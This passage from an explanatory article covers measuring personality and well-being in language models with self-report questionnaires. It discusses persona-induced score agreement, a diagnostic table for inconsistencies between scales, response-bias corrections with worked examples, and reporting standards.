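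These results come from models far smaller than the ones developers interview about their welfare, and the models answered without reasoning first. Self-reports didn't correlate better with the state before the question in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 27 billion parameters. For larger models, Martorell and Bianchi cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which found at most moderate correlations between self-rated sentiment and emotion probes. Anthropic read those probes only after the question, when agreement should be highest.

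### When personas behave as they answer

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that questionnaire scores can predict what a model writes. They tested 18 models with a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 11 tests of related characteristics. To get more than one profile from each model, they added short biographies to the prompt, such as "I like to remodel homes", and varied the instructions and the wording of the answer options. This produced 1,250 versions of each test for every model.

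To pass, a model's scores had to be internally consistent, agree across the two questionnaires, correlate clearly more with the same trait than with other traits, and relate to the other tests as strongly as people's scores do. Jung and colleagues count eight of the 18 models as passing, with larger models trained to follow instructions doing best. Contreras reports that agreement between measures reached about .80 to .90 in the best models.

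Serapio-García and colleagues then used prompts to set a model's personality. They used 104 adjectives to describe each of the five traits at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and combined each description with 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts. Under each prompt, a model answered the questionnaire and wrote social media posts, and the researchers had the personality expressed in the posts rated separately. The questionnaire scores tracked these ratings, so a model told to be very extraverted scored high on extraversion and also wrote extraverted posts. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), claims reliable and valid measurement only for some models "under specific prompting configurations".

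This result seems to contradict the studies of default models, but the respondents are different. Suppose a model has a default self-report s and a default behaviour b, and a persona in the prompt shifts both by z. With errors e and e′,

self-report = s + z + e

behaviour = b + z + e′

Across many personas given to one model, s and b are constant, so they don't affect the correlation. The correlation depends only on how large the shifts are compared with the errors, and the shifts are very large because the personas span nine levels from one extreme to the other. Across many models without a persona, there is no z, and the correlation depends on whether s and b vary together.

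For example, Model A might rate its agreeableness at 4 but behave at a level of 3, while Model B rates itself at 3 but behaves at 4. If adopting a persona raises or lowers both scores by one point, self-reports predict behaviour perfectly within each model. But someone who used the questionnaire to choose the model that is more agreeable without a persona would choose the wrong one.

Someone building a tutor or a game character can reasonably use a persona's score to check whether a prompt has worked. The score tests whether the model follows the same description in two formats. The description is in the context both times, so the model can respond consistently without knowing anything about itself. When the prompt contains no persona, the respondent is usually the Assistant, and what it says about itself has to come from training.

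Even for personas, agreement between scores and behaviour may not last. *Stable Personas* shows that a persona can fade during a conversation while its questionnaire scores hold steady. A score taken together with a few short posts is therefore decent evidence about short posts, but weak evidence about the persona's behaviour an hour into a conversation.

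## How to diagnose an apparent inconsistency between scales

A model can score quite differently on two questionnaires that should measure the same trait. A reversed answer key, a few refusals or a change of model version can produce such a difference, so it helps to check for these before concluding that the model lacks the trait or that the more plausible score is correct.

### Mechanical causes first

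When clinical psychologists interpret the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true/false questionnaire that people sometimes have reason to distort, for example in custody disputes, they already check first for problems unrelated to what the items say. The training slides in University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015) start with blank answers, random answers, and answering "true" or "false" to everything, then move on to exaggerating or hiding symptoms.

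Careless answers can look dishonest, which is one reason for this order. Burchett, Dragon and colleagues (2016), in *'False Feigners'*, took four samples of people who had answered properly and replaced growing shares of their answers with random ones, or with the same answer every time. This affected five of the seven scales meant to detect exaggeration or concealment. First screening out inconsistent respondents caught most of the false alarms, but not all. The older MMPI-2 has a 15-item scale to detect people who claim unusual virtues, and "false" is the virtuous answer to every item, so someone who answers "false" throughout gets the highest possible score.

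The table adapts this approach to a language model that gets different scores on two scales.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or polarity error | Score an invented respondent whose correct score is known, and read some raw answers | The invented respondent gets the wrong score |
| Changed model version | Compare the logged identifiers and dates, then run both scales on one version | The gap disappears on a single version |
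| Refusals and unscorable answers | Count them by item, then fill the gaps with the lowest and the highest possible answers | The gap is small enough for the missing answers to explain |
| Sampling noise | Repeat both scales in fresh contexts | The average gap shrinks toward zero |
| Directional response bias | Compare forward items with raw reverse items, and the forward items of one scale with those of the other | b is far from zero, and the two sets of forward items agree |
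| Misread negation | Average the reverse items with and without a negation separately | Only the negated items are out of line |
| Answer format | Give both scales the same answer options, then exchange their original formats | The gap closes, or changes direction with the exchange |
| Item order and context | Give every item in a fresh context, then restore the original order and surrounding text | The gap appears only with the original order or text |
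| Different persona or entity addressed | Name the same respondent in both prompts | The gap closes |
| Socially desirable responding | Rate how flattering each item is, and compare equally flattering items | The gap shrinks, but b stays the same |
| Easier items on one scale | Give both scales to other models | Most models have a similar gap |
| Two constructs under one name | Write a parallel form of each scale | Each scale agrees with its own parallel form but not with the other scale |
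| No trait at all | Check whether items about the trait agree better with each other than with unrelated items, in several wordings | They don't |

Several of the early tests need only the existing records, while the later ones require new items or other models. The later tests also depend on the earlier ones. For example, suppose a respondent with a well-being of 4.2 and no bias averages 4.2 on forward items and 1.8 on reverse items. If the survey software has already flipped the reverse answers but the researcher treats them as raw, both averages will be 4.2. The bias formulas will then give a bias (b) of 1.2 and a well-being (θ) of 3.0, as they would for a respondent that agrees with everything. Repeating the questionnaire wouldn't reveal the mistake.

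Errors of this kind can last for years. In 2010, Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin reported that people high in psychoticism, a trait that includes tough-mindedness and risk-taking, were more conservative, when they were actually more liberal. According to their 2016 corrigendum to *The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes*, the codebook listed the reverse of the actual coding, and three later papers repeated the error. The authors and reviewers had found the reversed result reasonable because some psychoticism items resemble authoritarianism. Steven Ludeke told Retraction Watch that he noticed the error as a student because he had recently read many other papers on the topic. The authors found its source only by going back to the original data.

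A plausible result is therefore a poor check on polarity. A better check is to score an invented respondent that gives the highest answer to every forward item and the lowest to every reverse item. If the scoring is correct, this respondent must get the highest possible score. The researcher should also check which end of the answer scale means agreement, since some questionnaires assign 1 to the strongest agreement. In the study of fifteen outcomes in five formats, Hung found reversed direction labels in the exchange-rate format and corrected them before using it. Hung had also decided in advance to distinguish sign errors from real disagreements when reporting results.

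Model names need checking just as carefully, because models with similar names can score very differently. On the main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires, scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. A researcher who compares one scale from a published study of "GPT-5.4" with another from a new run could easily be comparing two different models.

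Missing answers make a score less certain. On a five-point scale, each missing answer could have been anything from 1 to 5, so the range of possible average scores is four times the share of missing answers. If 10% are missing, the range is 0.4 points. If 37% are missing, about the share of Claude's answers that Hung couldn't use, the range is about 1.5 points, enough to explain most gaps between scales. According to the MMPI-2 slides, missing answers matter little when a person has answered 90% of a scale. That rule is less safe for a model that refuses particular items because of their content.

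A short trial before the study isn't enough to rule out refusals. Hung gave each model 50 test questions and included the models that engaged with at least half of them. All eight models passed, but Claude refused 18.4% of the questions in the main study.

### A gap that bias explains, and one that it doesn't

Suppose Model G scores 4.2 out of 5 on a well-being scale with only forward-worded items and 3.4 on a balanced one. The scoring is correct, one version of the model answered every item, and the scores barely change over repeated runs. The next step is to look at the forward and reverse items of the balanced scale separately. The table shows these results for Model G and for Model H, which scores 4.2 and 3.5 on the same two scales.

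| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| All-forward scale, X | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Balanced scale: forward mean, F | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Balanced scale: raw reverse mean, R | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Bias, b | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trait, θ (the balanced score) | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| All-forward scale minus bias, X − b | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Gap that remains | 0 | 0.6 |

Correcting the all-forward score for a bias of 0.8 removes Model G's gap. Correcting for Model H's bias hardly changes its gap, because the bias is only 0.1.

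There is a quicker way to get the last row. Since F = θ + b, the remaining gap is

(X − b) − θ = X − F

The correction is therefore to compare the all-forward scale with only the forward-worded items of the balanced scale. This leaves out the reverse-worded items, so misreading them can't create or hide a gap between the scores.

Misreading affects which of Model G's scores is right. A model with a well-being of 4.2 and no bias should average 1.8 on the reverse items. If two thirds of those items contain a "not" and the model misses every one, it will average 4.2 on the negated items and 1.8 on the others, or 3.4 overall. Model G's forward and reverse averages are also 4.2 and 3.4, but if misreading is the cause, the all-forward score of 4.2 is correct and the balanced score is too low. Averaging the negated and other reverse items separately distinguishes misreading from a constant bias,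 which would give 3.4 for both.

For Model H, it is worth checking that 0.6 is larger than chance would produce. Suppose X varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and F, which averages fewer items, with one of 0.4. For independent runs, the standard error of X − F over k runs is

√((0.3² + 0.4²)/k) = 0.5/√k

With one run of each scale, the 95% interval extends about 1.0 point either side of the estimate, so the gap could easily be noise. With ten runs of each, it extends about 0.3 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

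### When bias doesn't carry over

The correction assumes that the model has the same bias on both scales. The all-forward scale has no reverse items, so it can't be used to check this. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less stable between types of instrument than within one, so the assumption is reasonable for two similar questionnaires but not for a questionnaire and a gambling task.

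Two questionnaires can differ in ways that change the response bias. A model that tends to answer 4 leans toward agreement on a five-point scale, but 4 is the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A model that denies having feelings may reject the items on an emotional scale but answer items about purpose or independence normally. If one scale uses a running context, the model's early answers may influence later ones.

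Model H's remaining gap would vanish if its bias on the all-forward scale were 0.7 instead of 0.1. To check the bias, the researcher can write reverse versions of some of that scale's items, preferably without negations, and run them under the same conditions. If the bias estimated with these items is close to 0.7, it explains the gap. If it is close to 0.1, the researcher can look for other causes.

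### Explaining the remaining 0.6

Of the possible causes, answer format is the easiest to test. Lin cites Oh and Demberg (2025), who found that models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Lin also describes an experiment on social understanding by Strachan and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 did badly when asked directly whether a character knew something, but did well when asked whether the character was more likely to know it or not. The direct question had apparently measured GPT-4's tendency to avoid definite answers. A well-being scale that requires a definite answer could produce a low score for the same reason.

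The surrounding text can also matter a lot. Hung cites Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who found that changing the deployment context shifted the rates at which models traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47.

Item order may matter less, at least for a model with a well-defined persona. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave an 18-item personality questionnaire to models playing 75 personas, five times each in different random orders. Of the 9,000 scores on narrow traits, 61% were identical all five times, and 78% varied by no more than a third of a point. With three items per trait, a third of a point means one answer moved by one step. In that experiment, a gap of 0.6 from order alone would be unusually large, although a model without a persona may be less consistent.

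The two prompts may also address different respondents. One might ask "you" to answer, while the other asks for the functional equivalent of a human feeling. Plisiecki and colleagues compared these framings on a score that emphasises items on which models agree more when they answer as a typical human. The two rankings of the 50 models correlated at only .48. Variance between models on a typical item was also about 20% higher when they were asked about functional equivalents. If Model H's gap closes when both prompts name the same respondent, its original scores may both accurately describe different things.

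Desirability is hard to separate from well-being, because most people would consider high well-being both pleasant and good to report. Plisiecki and colleagues had student raters judge separately how pleasant an item's content would be for the respondent and how favourably agreeing with it would portray the respondent. A private struggle, for example, can be unpleasant without reflecting badly on anyone. Comparing items that are equally pleasant but differ in how flattering they are would show whether Model H's gap follows desirability.

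The researcher should also give both scales to other models. "My life is going reasonably well" is easier to agree with than "My life could hardly be better", so a scale of mild statements produces higher scores at the same level of well-being. If most models score about 0.6 higher on the all-forward scale, the gap is not evidence of anything specific to Model H. Average scores from people are a weaker substitute, because an item that is easy for people to agree with may be hard for a model to agree with.

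The scales may also measure different things. The five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale and the 42-item Ryff scale both count as measures of well-being, but the first asks for an overall judgment of one's life and the second covers six areas, including autonomy and relationships. A model could describe itself as satisfied but not autonomous without contradicting itself. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures are equivalent because they share a name. Lin advises naming a scale after the behaviour it measures, and keeping the human name only if researchers have shown that the measurement is equivalent for humans and models. For example, he suggests "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness" for a model that structures its answers carefully.

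It makes sense to ask whether there is a trait at all only after these tests. One way to test a single model is to give it items about several traits and calculate what share of the variance in its answers comes from differences between the traits' averages. If items about well-being agree no better with each other than with items about curiosity or honesty, that share will be close to what random grouping would give. Bias has to be removed first because it makes the answers to forward items similar, whatever their subject.

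*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that items grouped by trait in established questionnaires, but not in the probabilities that models assigned to replies in realistic situations. The study suggests that models may recognise the questionnaires' wording, which is a reason to test new wordings. However, the models could still have a trait that the realistic situations failed to bring out. A result of "no trait" is always provisional because a better scale could still find one.

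### When an inconsistency is informative

Some differences between scales aren't errors to remove. They can show how a model's answers depend on its persona, its circumstances or the subject, as long as the same differences come back in new runs. Suppose two models rate how much they enjoy a conversation, in four situations and on two occasions:

| | Coding | Repetitive work | Harsh criticism | Open discussion | Average |
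|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J, occasion 1 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| Model J, occasion 2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.25 |
| Model K, occasion 1 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| Model K, occasion 2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.25 |

The averages are the same in every row, and the two models' individual ratings are also the same on the first occasion. But only Model J's ratings vary with the situation in a way that repeats. An average of 3.25 describes Model J poorly because the model reliably gives high ratings in two situations and low ones in the other two. All models may rate coding above criticism, so a researcher would have to subtract the average pattern of other models to learn whether this pattern is peculiar to Model J.

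Psychologists had a similar debate about people. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour varies much more between situations than trait theories implied, and that correlations across situations rarely exceed about .30. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that this variation can be stable. At a summer camp, they and their colleagues found that some children became aggressive mainly when peers teased them, and others mainly when adults corrected them. Two children with the same average level of aggression could therefore have different personalities, each made up of stable "if this happens, then I do that" patterns.

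The comparison with language models is useful but imperfect. The same child was clearly present in every situation at the camp, but changing a model's prompt may change the situation, the persona or both. If a prompt turns the assistant into a tired nurse, lower well-being scores are better evidence about the nurse character than about how the assistant reacts to nursing. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by keeping the respondent's description fixed and changing only the surrounding events.

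Repeatability is a weaker test for models than for people, because trivial features of a prompt can have repeatable effects. For example, asking for answers inside a code block reliably raised Claude Opus 4's score on the Ryff scale, but this is unlikely to mean that code blocks improve its well-being. A pattern is more informative if it persists when the researcher rewords the situation and also appears in new situations of the same kind. If harsh criticism from one user lowers a model's ratings, harsh criticism from another user about a different task should lower them too.

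Such patterns may repeat more reliably for some personas than for others. In *LLMs and Personalities*, the effect of model size was most predictable for the assistant persona, while personas with clinical conditions gave more variable and sometimes extreme answers. A pattern that repeats for the assistant therefore needs to be checked separately for other personas.

### What a study should report

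Readers can work through these causes only if the study reports enough information. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a general starting point. The researchers asked a panel of experts, 80 in the final round, to vote on possible items and kept those that more than two thirds supported. The 14 items include the exact model version, the date of access, the number of runs, the full prompts, whether the model saw earlier exchanges, and how the answers were processed.

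The checklist covers all behavioural research with language models, so it has no items about keying or reliability coefficients. A study that uses self-report scales should report at least the following. The entries on the right show what a report on Model H might contain.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Respondent | The default assistant, with no persona in the prompt |
| Model version | Full dated identifier, provider, dates of access, programming interface |
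| Runs | Ten per scale, at temperature 1 |
| Contexts | A fresh context for every item, no stored memory, full prompts in an appendix |
| Keying | All-forward scale: 20 forward items. Balanced scale: 10 forward and 10 reverse, of which 4 contain a negation |
| Forward and reverse means | F = 3.6 and raw R = 2.6, giving b = 0.1 and θ = 3.5 |
| Agreement between runs | Standard deviations of 0.3 for X and 0.4 for F; no ICC, because there is only one model |
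| Missing answers | Refusals and formatting failures, counted separately for each item |

A study that includes several models should report an ICC with its confidence interval, the variance within and between models, and the form of the coefficient, including whether it describes a single run or an average. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, three students rated how much each item concerned inner life. The consistency ICC was .70 for one rater and .875 for the average of all three. A reader who took the second figure for the first could badly overestimate how much to trust a single rating.

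The number of missing answers also matters in larger studies. In the same archive of 50 models, 41 answered every analysed item of the Beck Anxiety Inventory, but only nine answered every analysed item of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. An analysis limited to complete answers would therefore compare anxiety scores from two very different groups of models.

Feuerriegel and colleagues note that some newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer let researchers set the temperature. For these models, the spread between repeated runs is the reader's most direct evidence of how random the answers were.
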